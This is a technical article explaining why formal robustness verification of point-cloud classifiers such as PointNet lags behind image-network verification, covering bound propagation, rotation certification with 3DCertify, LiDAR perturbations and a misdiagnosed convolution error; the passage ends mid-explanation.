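# Why robustness verification of point-cloud networks such as PointNet lags behind verification of image networks

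## PointNet and layer-by-layer verification

A robustness verifier is a program that tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter a neural network's answer. Most verifiers work on networks that classify images. Other networks process point clouds, which are sets of 3D positions such as those produced by a car's laser scanner (LiDAR). The first verifier for point-cloud networks appeared in 2021, and only a few others have followed. Driverless cars use these networks to recognise nearby objects, which is the usual reason for wanting to verify them.

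In *PCV*, Sarker, Ahmad and Dwyer (2023) attributed the lag in point-cloud verification to the networks' complex architecture and 3D convolution. For these reasons, they wrote, "no verifiers can perform the basic layer-wise verification". Layer-wise verification means computing bounds on each layer's outputs from the bounds on the layers before it, up to the class scores. But two published tools already did this for versions of PointNet, the network that Sarker and colleagues set out to verify.

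PCV adds adversarial noise to a set of test clouds and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) introduced 3DCertify, which carries bounds through a slightly simplified PointNet to prove that its label stays the same under rotations, twists or small shifts of the points. 3DVerifier (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) carries bounds through PointNets that keep the part 3DCertify leaves out.

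The claim was false when it appeared, and the *PCV* report cites neither tool. The claim had some basis, since the image-verification software tried for the report rejected its PointNet because of the type of convolution in the network. Layer-by-layer work also continued afterwards. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) describes a verifier built on 3DCertify and reports results for seven PointNets. The lag still needs explaining, starting with what these tools have to compute.

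### Points instead of pixels

A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with x, y and z coordinates. Some clouds also include values such as colour, but the basic version of PointNet takes only the coordinates as input, so a cloud of 1,024 points is a list of 3,072 numbers.

Images and point clouds are both stored as lists of numbers, but the numbers mean different things. A pixel's position in the array determines its location in the picture, and its value is its brightness. In a point cloud, the values are the points' coordinates, and the order of the points has no meaning. Changing a value in a point cloud therefore moves a point, whereas changing a value in an image only makes a pixel brighter or darker. The points are also unevenly spaced, with some regions dense and others empty.

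A point cloud of a chair describes the same chair whatever order its points are listed in, so the network's answer must not depend on that order. N points have N! possible orders, a number with more than 2,600 digits for 1,024 points. *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) compared three ways of removing the dependence on order: sorting the points first, feeding them as a sequence to a recurrent network and shuffling the sequence during training, or processing each point separately and merging the results with a symmetric function. A symmetric function, such as a sum or a maximum, gives the same result for its inputs in any order.

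In more than one dimension, no way of sorting the points is stable in general when they move slightly, so a tiny shift can send a point from near the top of the list to far down it. This hurts learning and would also hurt verification, because a small change to the cloud would become a large change to the network's input.

Qi and colleagues ran the comparison on ModelNet40, a benchmark of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 classes. They sampled 1,024 surface points per object and scaled each cloud to fit a sphere of radius 1. A plain network reached 24.2 percent accuracy on unsorted points and 45.0 percent on sorted ones, while the recurrent network reached 78.5 percent. Averaging over the points gave 83.8 percent, and taking the maximum, the method they chose, gave 87.1 percent.

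### The layers of PointNet

PointNet, published at a 2017 conference, starts with a T-Net, a sub-network that computes a matrix (here 3 by 3) from the whole cloud and multiplies every point by it. This is meant to bring each object into a standard pose before further processing. The T-Net is itself a small PointNet, with layers of width 64, 128 and 1,024 that process each point, a maximum over the points, and two further layers of width 512 and 256.

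The next two layers each have width 64 and are shared, meaning that the same weights apply to every point. In effect, one small network runs once per point and turns its three coordinates into 64 features. At this stage, a point's features depend on the other points only through the T-Net's matrix.

A second T-Net then computes a 64-by-64 matrix and multiplies every point's 64 features by it. Because a matrix with 4,096 entries is much harder to train than one with nine, Qi and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective that keeps the matrix close to orthogonal. Such a matrix roughly rotates the feature space, which loses no information. Three more shared layers follow, with widths of 64, 128 and 1,024.

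Each point now has 1,024 features, and global max pooling merges the points by keeping only the largest value of each feature across the cloud. If three points have the values 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1 for some feature, the result is 0.7 regardless of their order. This reduces a table with one row per point to a single row of 1,024 numbers. The classifier, with layers of width 512 and 256, turns that row into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label.

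PointNet applies batch normalisation and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) between its layers. Batch normalisation rescales each feature, and the rescaling is fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as another linear step. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged.

The two T-Nets hold about three quarters of the full classifier's parameters, which number 3.5 million with them and 0.8 million without. They raise accuracy on ModelNet40 by 2.1 percentage points, from 87.1 to 89.2 percent. Removing them is therefore an attractive option for verification. Lorenz and colleagues removed them and otherwise kept the layer widths of the original classifier. Mu and colleagues kept the T-Net arrangement, under the name JANet (joint alignment network), and derived bounds for the multiplication in it.

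### What a proof has to establish

The PointNet paper called the network robust, based on measurements of its accuracy on damaged point clouds. With half the points missing, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the remaining points were chosen. But these figures are averages over many clouds, with damage that wasn't designed to fool the network, whereas an adversary searches for a single change that does fool it.

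Local robustness is the stricter property. Take a cloud with correct label c and a set of permitted clouds around it, here all those in which no coordinate of any point has moved by more than epsilon. The network is locally robust at that cloud if it assigns the label c to every cloud in the set. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) expresses this condition for classifiers in terms of scores, requiring the score of c to exceed that of every other class throughout the set. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a test suite for verifiers, writes the condition as h(x) > 0 for all x in the set, where h is a function of the network's outputs. For a classifier, h can be the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes.

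The set is infinite, so testing cannot establish the property, and a verifier has to reason about the whole set at once. A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust, and incomplete if it may fail to prove that a robust input is robust. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since one that always answers "cannot tell" is sound.

Exact methods are both sound and complete. They pass the problem to a general-purpose solver, either a logic solver that also handles arithmetic (SMT) or an optimiser that allows on/off variables (mixed-integer linear programming). Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the solver searches the combinations of these cases for one in which a wrong class gets the highest score. With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2^n combinations. PointNet's shared layers contain 64 + 64 + 64 + 128 + 1,024 = 1,344 ReLUs per point even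 without the T-Nets, or about 1.4 million for a cloud of 1,024 points. Many of these will be limited to one case when epsilon is small, but Lorenz and colleagues still judged point-cloud models too complex for exact verification, and Mu and colleagues note that the exact problem is NP-hard.

Both groups therefore gave up completeness and used linear relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear operation with linear lower and upper bounds that hold over the range of inputs that can occur. The bounds allow some outputs that the real network can never produce. A proof that covers these extra outputs also covers the real ones, so the method is still sound, but it sometimes fails to prove robustness when the network is robust.

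Even a verifier that is sound in theory can be wrong about a deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that verifiers bound a network's output under exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. They built networks that detect these details and change their behaviour in response, and the networks fooled every verifier tested. Because these networks were deliberately malicious, the result is little guide to how often an ordinary PointNet would be wrongly verified as robust.

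Programming errors in the verifier may be a more common concern. They are usually caught by finding a counterexample to a property that the verifier reports as proved. *SoundnessBench* notes that such a result is hard to check when only one verifier reports a proof and no other can refute it. This is presumably common for PointNet, which has so few verifiers.

### Bounds on a single neuron

Lorenz and colleagues describe the general scheme. The verifier first encloses all permitted inputs in a convex shape. It then pushes this shape through the network to get an output shape that contains every set of class scores the network could produce for those inputs. Finally, it checks that every set of scores in the output shape gives the correct label.

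For small shifts, the first step is trivial because the permitted positions of a point already form a box. The second step is harder. Its simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes.

Take a point at (0.2, 0.1, 0.4) and a neuron in the first shared layer with weights (1, −1, 0.5), and ignore the T-Net. The neuron's output is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Now let every coordinate move by up to epsilon = 0.01, which is a hundredth of the radius of the sphere that holds the cloud:

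- x lies between 0.19 and 0.21 and contributes between 0.19 and 0.21.
- y lies between 0.09 and 0.11. The negative weight swaps the ends, so it contributes between −0.11 and −0.09.
- z lies between 0.39 and 0.41 and contributes between 0.195 and 0.205.

The lower ends add up to 0.275 and the upper ends to 0.325, or 0.3 ± 0.025. Multiplying epsilon by the sum of the absolute weights gives the same margin more quickly, since 0.01 × (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.025. These limits are exact, because the point (0.19, 0.11, 0.39) produces 0.275 and the opposite corner of the box produces 0.325.

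PointNet applies the same weights to every point, but the points' coordinates differ, so a verifier must compute separate bounds for every neuron at each point.

### The ReLU

The range from 0.275 to 0.325 lies entirely above zero, so a ReLU leaves it unchanged. It would map a range entirely below zero to zero. The verifier loses no precision in either case.

Difficulty arises when the range includes both negative and positive values. If the same neuron has a bias of −0.29, a constant that the layer adds to the weighted sum, its value z becomes 0.01 ± 0.025 and runs from l = −0.015 to u = 0.035. Over that range, the graph of the ReLU is flat at zero up to z = 0 and then rises at 45 degrees, so no single straight line matches it.

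The relaxation that Mu and colleagues use, which they took over from image verifiers, puts one line above the kink and one below. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

upper line = u(z − l) / (u − l) = 0.7z + 0.0105

The lower line can be either the constant 0 or z itself, since neither ever exceeds the ReLU. The rule is to use the one that forms the smaller triangle with the upper line. The triangle's area is ½|l|(u − l) for z and ½u(u − l) for 0, so the lower line is z when u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. Here u = 0.035 is larger than |l| = 0.015, so the lower line is z.

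The triangle contains the whole graph of the ReLU, along with points that are not on it. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything from 0 to 0.0105. At z = −0.015 it allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. Each straddling neuron adds a little of this slack, and the bounds for later layers are computed from the already loosened ones.

### Why lines do better than intervals

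Bounding the output of that ReLU by the interval from 0 to 0.035 would be simpler, but it would lose the information about which inputs produce which outputs. A small network from Mu and colleagues shows the effect of this loss. It has two inputs, p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, and each can change by up to 1, a large epsilon that keeps the arithmetic simple. The first layer computes a = p₁ + p₂, which ranges from −1 to 3, and b = p₂ − p₁, which ranges from −3 to 1. Both values go through a ReLU, and the next layer adds the results to get s.

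With intervals, the first ReLU's output a is at most 3 and the second's output b is at most 1, so s is at most 4. But a reaches 3 only when p₁ = 2 and b reaches 1 only when p₁ = 0, which cannot both happen at once. The true maximum of s is 3.

Lines keep part of this dependence. The upper line for the first ReLU is 0.75a + 0.75 and for the second 0.25b + 0.75. Adding them and writing a and b out in terms of the inputs gives

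s ≤ 0.5p₁ + p₂ + 1.5

which is at most 3.5 over the permitted inputs. In the sum, p₁ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and partly cancels, which is how the bound drops from 4 to 3.5.

In a deeper network, the same substitution continues backwards, layer by layer, until only the input coordinates remain. At each step, the upper bound uses a neuron's upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The shortcut with the absolute weights then gives the final number. Global max pooling also needs a linear enclosure, over as many inputs as the cloud has points, and this enclosure is much harder to make tight.

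Linear bounds can be looser than interval bounds. In this example, the lower linear bounds give only s ≥ p₁ + p₂, which can be as low as −1, while the interval bound gives s ≥ 0 because a ReLU is never negative. DeepPoly, the image verifier on which 3DCertify builds, keeps both kinds of bound for each neuron.

### The test on the class scores

At the last layer, the verifier computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class minus the score of each other class, which for ModelNet40 means 39 differences. If all the lower bounds are above zero, this proves that no permitted change can alter the label. Bounding each difference directly gives a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately and subtracting, again because the shared inputs partly cancel.

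A negative lower bound on the correct class's lead does not settle whether a network is robust. Suppose the small network above has two classes, and the correct one leads by 3.2 − s. Since s never exceeds 3, the lead never falls below 0.2, and the network is robust. But the linear bound only guarantees s ≤ 3.5, which gives a lead of at least −0.3, so the verifier reports a failure. Lorenz and colleagues call this kind of false alarm a false positive. Showing that a network is not robust requires an input that it misclassifies, and here none exists.

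One remedy is to split the input set and verify each piece separately. If p₁ lies between 1 and 2, a is never negative and b is never positive, so ReLU(a) = a, ReLU(b) = 0, and s is at most 3. If p₁ lies between 0 and 1, the ranges of a and b shrink and the same lines give s ≤ 2.67. The lead stays positive in both halves, so the proof succeeds.

Lorenz and colleagues split the range of rotation angles into steps of 2 degrees. This works because a rotation about one axis has a single parameter. Shifting 1,024 points independently involves 3,072 parameters, so halving each range would create 2^3072 pieces.

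Mu and colleagues search for the largest epsilon at which the proof still succeeds, rather than fixing epsilon in advance. They start at 0.05 and narrow it down by binary search in at most ten rounds. The result is a certified radius, a lower bound on the true limit for a given cloud. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and between the two bounds it is unknown whether the network is robust. For a five-layer PointNet without T-Nets, on clouds of 64 points, the certified radius averaged 0.0137, while one standard gradient-based attack needed shifts of 0.0222 on average.

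Some of such a gap certainly comes from the verifier, though it is hard to say in general how much. On clouds of 1,024 points, Lorenz and colleagues certified 28.1 percent of the correctly classified objects against rotations of up to 3 degrees using DeepPoly's standard bound for the maximum, and 37.1 percent using a tighter bound of their own. The network was the same in both runs, so the additional objects were robust even though the standard bound could not certify them.

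## Which changes to a point cloud a proof must cover

A proof of local robustness holds only for a specified set of point clouds, so its value depends on how well that set matches what can happen to the input. The set used so far lets every coordinate move by up to epsilon. But an object can also turn or bend as a whole, and a scanner can miss points or record extra ones. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) sorts attacks on LiDAR networks into moving, adding and removing points. Rotations only move points, but a verifier has to treat them separately because all the points move together.

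### Independent shifts

If every coordinate can move by up to epsilon, each point can be anywhere in a cube with sides of 2 epsilon, and the permitted clouds of n points form a box in 3n dimensions. Image verifiers also start from a box, with a range of brightness for each pixel instead of a range for each coordinate. They can use this set unchanged, so it does little to explain why point-cloud verification lags behind.

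A proof must also cover the many clouds in the box that no ordinary disturbance would produce. For example, neighbouring points on a flat tabletop can move in opposite directions, which makes the surface rough.

Another option is to limit the total movement. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared coordinate changes. Moving every coordinate of a 1,024-point cloud by 0.01 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 0.55. Under the same limit, an attacker could instead move only one point, by more than half the radius of the sphere that holds the cloud.

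### Rotations and other deformations

Rotating a point (x, y, z) about the vertical z-axis by an angle θ moves it to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z)

One angle determines the new position of every point. The rotated versions of a 1,024-point cloud therefore lie on a curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Lorenz and colleagues also certify three other transformations:

- Shearing slides each point sideways in proportion to its height, so x becomes x + θ₁z and y becomes y + θ₂z.
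- Twisting rotates each point about the z-axis by the angle θz, which turns the top of the object relative to the bottom.
- Tapering multiplies x and y by ½θ₁²z + θ₂z + 1, a factor that changes with height.

A proof doesn't need to cover shifting or resizing the whole object when the standard preprocessing is used, because that step centres each cloud and scales it to the unit sphere, which undoes both changes.

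A box fits such a curve poorly. Rotating a cloud by 3 degrees moves a point at distance 1 from the axis by 0.052, so the box has to allow a shift that large at that point. It also lets the x and y coordinates of all 1,024 points vary separately, giving it 2,048 free parameters instead of one. The box around a rotating chair includes clouds in which the left half of the chair has turned clockwise and the right half anticlockwise.

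Whether points move together or independently makes a large difference to what a verifier can prove. Lorenz and colleagues certified 97.8 percent of objects against rotations of up to 1 degree about the z-axis, which move the outermost points by up to about 0.017. They certified none against independent shifts of up to 0.01 when the network had ordinary training. The two tests may have used different networks, but the difference was probably too small to explain this gap.

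Rotating an image is harder to describe than rotating a point cloud. The new coordinates of a rotated point follow directly from a smooth formula, but an image's pixels stay on a fixed grid, so software has to interpolate the brightness of each new pixel from several old ones. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls geometric robustness of images "intrinsically a much harder problem" than robustness to independent pixel changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) have since presented a faster and more precise image verifier for rotation, scaling, shearing and translation in *Certified geometric robustness*.

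### The Taylor relaxation

To use that formula, 3DCertify needs linear lower and upper bounds on each coordinate in terms of the angle. It takes the tangent line at the middle of the angle range and adds a bound on the error.

Let g(θ) be one coordinate of one point after the transformation, and let t be the midpoint of the permitted range of θ. Taylor's theorem gives

g(θ) = g(t) + (θ − t) g′(t) + R, where R = ½(θ − t)² g″(ξ)

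for some ξ between t and θ. The first two terms are the tangent line, and R is the error. The value of ξ is unknown, but it lies somewhere in the permitted range. The verifier therefore evaluates R by interval arithmetic, with the whole range in place of both θ and ξ. This gives two constants, L and U, such that L ≤ R ≤ U for every permitted angle. The tangent line plus L is a lower bound on the coordinate, and the tangent line plus U is an upper bound.

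The method works for any transformation with continuous second derivatives, including combinations of the four above. With several parameters, the linear part has one term for each parameter, and the error has a second-derivative term for each pair of parameters.

Lorenz and colleagues use the point (1, 1, 1) as an example, rotated by up to 90 degrees either way. The midpoint is t = 0, the rotated x-coordinate is cos θ − sin θ, and its tangent line is 1 − θ. The second derivative is −cos ξ + sin ξ. Over this range the cosine lies between 0 and 1 and the sine between −1 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts the second derivative between −2 and 1. The factor ½θ² lies between 0 and π²/8. Multiplying the two intervals gives

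−π²/4 ≤ R ≤ π²/8

or about −2.47 to 1.23. The bounds on the x-coordinate are therefore

1 − θ − 2.47 ≤ x ≤ 1 − θ + 1.23

The y-coordinate has the tangent line 1 + θ and the same error bounds. The z-coordinate doesn't change, so its error is zero.

These bounds are sound but very loose. At θ = 0 the true x-coordinate is 1, but the bounds allow anything from −1.47 to 2.23. Over a range of angles this wide, the Taylor relaxation is worse than applying interval arithmetic directly to cos θ − sin θ, which gives an interval from −1 to 2, narrower than the gap between the two lines.

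But the error shrinks with the square of the angle. For rotations of up to 1 degree either way, R lies between −0.000155 and 0, while the plain interval for x is still 0.035 wide, more than 200 times the gap between the lines.

The lines also keep the connection between the points. Every point's bounds depend on the same angle, so the verifier can continue its backward substitution past the coordinates to the angle, and the effects of different points partly cancel. Plain intervals lose this connection, so they allow the two halves of the chair to turn in opposite directions.

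For shearing, the formula is already linear in θ₁ and θ₂, so R is zero and the bounds on the input are exact. The share of certified objects still fell from 93.5 percent for shears of up to 0.02 to 70.7 percent for shears of up to 0.03. Because the input bounds are exact, either the bounds inside the network were too loose or the network misclassified some of the sheared objects.

### Splitting the angle range

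Narrow ranges give much tighter bounds, which is why Lorenz and colleagues split each rotation angle into pieces of 2 degrees.

Splitting a rotation of up to 60 degrees either way about one axis into 2-degree pieces gives 60 pieces. With more axes, the counts for each axis multiply, so even rotations of up to 5 degrees either way about each of three axes need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 pieces. Covering 60 degrees either way about all three axes would take 216,000.

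Splitting helps a great deal when the extra computation is feasible. For rotations about three axes, the Taylor relaxation certified only 8.7 percent of objects at up to 1.5 degrees, apparently without splitting. With splitting into eight pieces, it certified 69.6 percent at up to 2 degrees, even though this range is larger.

Each piece requires its own pass through the network. The fastest setting that Lorenz and colleagues report for their maximum averaged 56 seconds for a cloud of 64 points. At that rate, 125 pieces would take almost two hours for a single cloud.

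### What 3DCertify proved

The main rotation experiment used a PointNet without T-Nets and 100 objects from the ModelNet40 test set, with 64 points each. Lorenz and colleagues compared their Taylor relaxation with three other ways of describing the rotated clouds: plain intervals, an existing refinement that divides the intervals into 15,625 parts, and DeepG3D. DeepG3D is their point-cloud version of DeepG, an image tool that searches for the best linear bounds by sampling and optimisation. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified objects that each method certified.

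| Rotation, either way | Plain intervals | Refined intervals | DeepG3D | Taylor relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis, 20° | 70.7 | 84.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| One axis, 60° | 54.3 | 80.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Two axes, 5° | 6.5 | 10.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Two axes, 10° | 3.3 | 4.3 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Three axes, 2° | 1.1 | 1.1 | 72.8 | 69.6 |
| Three axes, 5° | 0.0 | 1.1 | 58.7 | 58.7 |

Plain intervals still certify about half of the objects for 60-degree rotations about one axis, but almost none when the objects can rotate about two or three axes. The share certified falls much less with the linear bounds.

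A range of 60 degrees either way covers a third of the directions an upright object can face. The preprocessing turned objects randomly about the vertical axis but did not tilt them, so the figures for two and three axes may be lower partly because the network is less robust to tilting, as well as because the proof is harder. With only 100 objects, a difference of one percentage point is about one object.

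The choice of network verifier mattered little. For rotations of up to 1 degree about one axis, the Taylor relaxation certified 97.8 percent of objects with DeepPoly and 95.7 percent with LiRPA, another image verifier. For the other deformations, the certified share fell quickly as the changes grew. Doubling the twist limit cut it from 76.1 to 23.9 percent, and doubling the taper limit cut it from 81.5 to 28.3 percent.

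Lorenz and colleagues describe the Taylor relaxation as a thousand times faster than DeepG3D. That figure comes from a combination of twisting, tapering and rotation, for which the Taylor relaxation took 65 milliseconds and DeepG3D took 65,447. Both certified only 5.4 percent of the objects at this setting, so the speed was of little use there. It was more useful for shearing, where the Taylor relaxation took 0.07 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for DeepG3D, and certified the same share of objects. The Taylor relaxation is occasionally less precise. For one combination of twisting and rotation, it certified 7.6 percent of the objects, while DeepG3D certified 16.3 percent.

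These times cover only the linear bounds on the input. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the method could give instant feedback in real-time applications, but the pass through the network still takes about a minute. In their largest test, they computed these bounds for a rotated cloud of 300,000 points in about a tenth of a second, but they did not verify a network on that cloud.

They also certified part segmentation, in which the network labels every point with the part it belongs to, such as an aeroplane's wing. A segmentation PointNet copies the pooled features back to every point and joins them to that point's own features. DeepPoly could not handle these two steps, so they wrote new relaxations for them. On clouds of 64 points from the ShapeNet-Part dataset, they certified 95.6 percent of the correctly labelled points against rotations of up to 10 degrees about the z-axis, compared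 with 32.2 percent using intervals. For 1,024 points and rotations of up to 5 degrees, the figure was 95.5 percent. These are percentages of points, not objects, so many objects could still contain a few points without a proof.

*TPC* (2022) and *3DeformRS* (2022) also certify rotations and other deformations, but they use random sampling rather than bounds on every layer.

### An attack that seems to contradict the proofs

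Lorenz and colleagues compare their results with an attack from *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020). They say the attack fools networks 95 percent of the time with rotations of at most 2.81 degrees about each axis, and conclude that the same model could not be certified beyond such small angles. This is hard to reconcile with a proof for 58.7 percent of objects at 5 degrees.

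One reason for the difference is that Zhao and colleagues attacked a different network, a PointNet they had trained themselves on clouds of 2,048 points. Another is that the 95 percent figure includes changes other than rotations.

Zhao and colleagues ran two attacks. The first tries up to 100 rotations per object and learns which ranges of angles are most likely to fool the network. The second starts from the best rotation the first one found and adjusts the entries of the rotation matrix by gradient descent, so it can stretch or squash the object as well as turn it. The limit on the angle applies only to the starting rotation.

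| Largest angle about each axis | Success with rotation only | Success with deformation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 11.25° | 69.5% | 99.8% |
| 5.63° | 18.0% | 98.2% |
| 2.81° | 5.5% | 95.5% |

The deformation is not negligible. The attack penalises the largest difference between AᵀA and the identity matrix, where A is the adjusted matrix, so the penalty is zero for a pure rotation. At the 2.81-degree limit, the penalty averaged 0.356 over the objects that the attack deformed. An object with that penalty is about 16 percent longer or 20 percent shorter in some direction.

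With rotations alone, the attack failed on 82 percent of objects at 5.63 degrees. That is easily compatible with a proof of robustness for 58.7 percent at 5 degrees, although a failed attack doesn't prove that an object is robust. The mistake is easy to make because the abstract by Zhao and colleagues describes the 95 percent rate as holding within a small range of rotations.

### Robustness to rotation and to noise

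Some networks are built so that rotating the cloud does not change their output, which makes a separate proof against rotation unnecessary. This design can have drawbacks. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) compared ten architectures on five datasets and measured how far a network's internal description of an object drifts between a mild and a severe disturbance.

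On ModelNet40, rotation about the vertical axis caused a drift of 0.259 in PointNet and almost none in RIConv, a rotation-invariant network. Random noise in the points' positions affected RIConv more, with a drift of 0.447 compared with 0.143 in PointNet. The rotation-invariant networks were among the most sensitive to noise on four of the five datasets. Random noise is milder than the worst case in a box of the same size, but these results are a reason to verify rotations and independent point shifts separately.

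### Adding and removing points

Removing one point from a cloud of 1,024 points reduces the number of coordinates from 3,072 to 3,069. A box has a fixed number of dimensions, so no single box contains both clouds. This problem rarely arises with images, because covering part of a picture changes the brightness of some pixels but not the number of pixels.

There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to remove ten points from 1,024, too many for a verifier to check separately. With PointNet, a verifier could in principle treat removals as movements instead. PointNet takes a maximum over the points, so a duplicate point has no effect, and removing a point is equivalent to moving it onto another one. But a box that covers these movements has to extend from each point to another, which is usually much further than 0.01 in a cloud of this size.

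Added points are even harder to cover, since an attacker may be able to put them almost anywhere. Even if their number is known, each one needs a range that covers the whole region where it could appear. Bounds over such a large range are likely to be too loose to prove anything. *PointCert* (Zhang, 2023) avoids this by limiting the number of points that change rather than the distance they move.

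*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on LiDAR perception, simulates a roadside device that sends laser signals to a passing car's scanner. Such a device can make real objects disappear or add thousands of false points to a single frame, enough to form the shape of an object.

### What a LiDAR scanner can record

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser pulses in known directions and calculates the distance to an obstacle from the time each pulse takes to return. Interfering with that time moves a point only along its ray, towards or away from the scanner. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) therefore allows its attacker only to remove points or move them along their rays, within a limited part of the scene.

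Movement along rays is convenient for a verifier because a point at distance r in direction d has the position r × d, which is linear in r. One parameter per point would describe the shift exactly, whereas the box needs three. Removing points still changes the size of the input.

Other disturbances are random. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) includes a LiDAR disturbance in which a point at distance d remains with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. If α is 0.02 per metre, about 82 percent of points remain at 10 metres and 37 percent at 50 metres. Because all the points could disappear, a proof for every possible outcome would have to cover an empty cloud, so a guarantee that holds with high probability makes more sense.

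A certificate against rotation does not cover everything that changes when an object turns in front of a real scanner. 3DCertify rotates the points that are already in the cloud. When the object itself turns, the scanner's rays hit different places on its surface, and some parts go out of sight while others come into view.

Changes to a point cloud can be abrupt. *Case Study* (2019) models the LiDAR of a small racing car as a set of distances to the surrounding walls. If a wall is half a metre away, a ray that meets it at an angle a from the perpendicular measures 0.5 / cos a metres. Turning the car by 1 degree changes this distance by less than a tenth of a millimetre if the ray starts out perpendicular to the wall, but increases it by about 32 centimetres if a goes from 80 to 81 degrees.

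A LiDAR ray can also pass the end of one wall and hit another, which makes the measured distance jump. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the verifier had to treat such cases separately. To prove that the car could take one corner safely from any starting position in a 20-centimetre range, the researchers split the range into 8,000 intervals of 0.025 millimetres. They divided an interval again if verifying it took more than 24 hours. Their proof also covered the car's motion and steering, so not all of this computation was due to the LiDAR.

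### Proving that an answer is correct

Geometry can also make verification more useful. For some point-cloud tasks, the correct answer follows from the coordinates. One example is estimating surface normals, the directions perpendicular to a surface at each point.

The correct normal of a flat surface can be computed from any three points on it that do not lie on one line, and it rotates with the surface. A verifier can therefore check whether a network's predicted normal stays close to the true one over a whole set of surfaces. Local robustness is a weaker property because it covers only a small region around one example, and someone has to supply the correct label for that example.

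This advantage depends on the task. No formula can classify an object as a chair or a stool from its coordinates, so a verifier for PointNet's object classes still has to start from labelled examples.

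## One-dimensional, two-dimensional and three-dimensional convolutions

PointNet contains no 3D convolution, although Sarker and colleagues blamed 3D convolution for part of the lag in verifying point-cloud networks. They had tried several times to use existing image verifiers on PointNet, but every attempt ended before a verifier had started on the network. The error they ran into came from a missing case in a conversion program.

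### The attempts to run existing verifiers

Sarker and colleagues first planned to use ImageStar, a method from the NNV toolbox for verifying image networks. NNV runs in MATLAB, for which no version of PointNet existed. They considered translating the verifier into PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, but found this too complicated. They also found NNV's instructions incomplete, and dropped the plan.

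For the other attempts, the researchers needed PointNet as an ONNX file, a common format that stores a network as a graph of standard operations so that other software can read it. They found no trained PointNet in this format. The original code used TensorFlow rather than PyTorch, so they wrote to its developers for a PyTorch version and spent a long time changing it until it would export to ONNX. They left out the segmentation part.

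They then passed the file to DNNV (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021), a front end for 13 verifiers. The user supplies an ONNX network, a property to prove and the name of a verifier. DNNV simplifies the network, converts the network and property to the verifier's format and runs the verifier. It then reports that the property is true, false or unknown, or that an error occurred.

Sarker, Dwyer and colleagues tried two of the 13 verifiers: Neurify, which computes tight bounds on a network's output, and Marabou, which is exact and SMT-based. Both runs stopped with the message "NotImplementedError: Non-2D convolutions are not supported". They then tried DNNF, a related tool that uses adversarial attacks to look for counterexamples, because it supports more types of convolution, but it stopped with the same message.

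They concluded that the network contained a convolution that was not 2D because each point has three coordinates.

### What the dimension of a convolution means

A convolution moves a small filter along the data and computes a weighted sum at every position, using the same weights each time. Its dimension is the number of directions in which the filter moves. On a colour photograph the filter moves across and down, so the convolution is two-dimensional, even though each pixel has three channels (red, green and blue). The filter covers all three channels at once. On a sound recording the filter moves in one direction, and on a medical scan of a whole organ it can move in three.

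PointNet treats the x, y and z coordinates as channels, as an image network treats the three colours. The input in the *PCV* experiments has the shape [64, 3, 1024], which for a PyTorch convolution means 64 clouds, three channels and 1,024 positions. The filter therefore moves in only one direction, along the list of points. In ONNX's *Conv* specification, the input shape consists of the batch size, the number of channels and one length for each direction the filter moves in. A 3D convolution would therefore need an input with five dimensions instead of three.

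The "non-2D" convolution in the error message was therefore one-dimensional. Mu and colleagues also describe PointNet's convolutions as one-dimensional and contrast them with the two-dimensional convolutions of image networks.

### Shared layers as convolutions

PointNet's shared layers apply the same weights to every point separately, which doesn't look much like a convolution. The connection is easiest to see by starting with a wider filter. Let xᵢ be the features of the i-th point in the list. A one-dimensional convolution of width three computes

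yᵢ = W₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + W₀xᵢ + W₁xᵢ₊₁ + b

This would be a bad choice for a point cloud, because it mixes each point with whichever points happen to be next to it in the list. A filter of width one keeps only the middle term:

yᵢ = W₀xᵢ + b

This is PointNet's shared layer. In the first such layer, W₀ has 64 rows and three columns, and one row could hold the weights (1, −1, 0.5) of the neuron from the earlier example.

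The same layer can also be written as a two-dimensional convolution. Store the cloud as a picture that is 1,024 pixels high and one pixel wide, with the three coordinates as channels. A filter of one by one pixel then computes, at the pixel in row i,

yᵢ,₁ = W₀xᵢ,₁ + b

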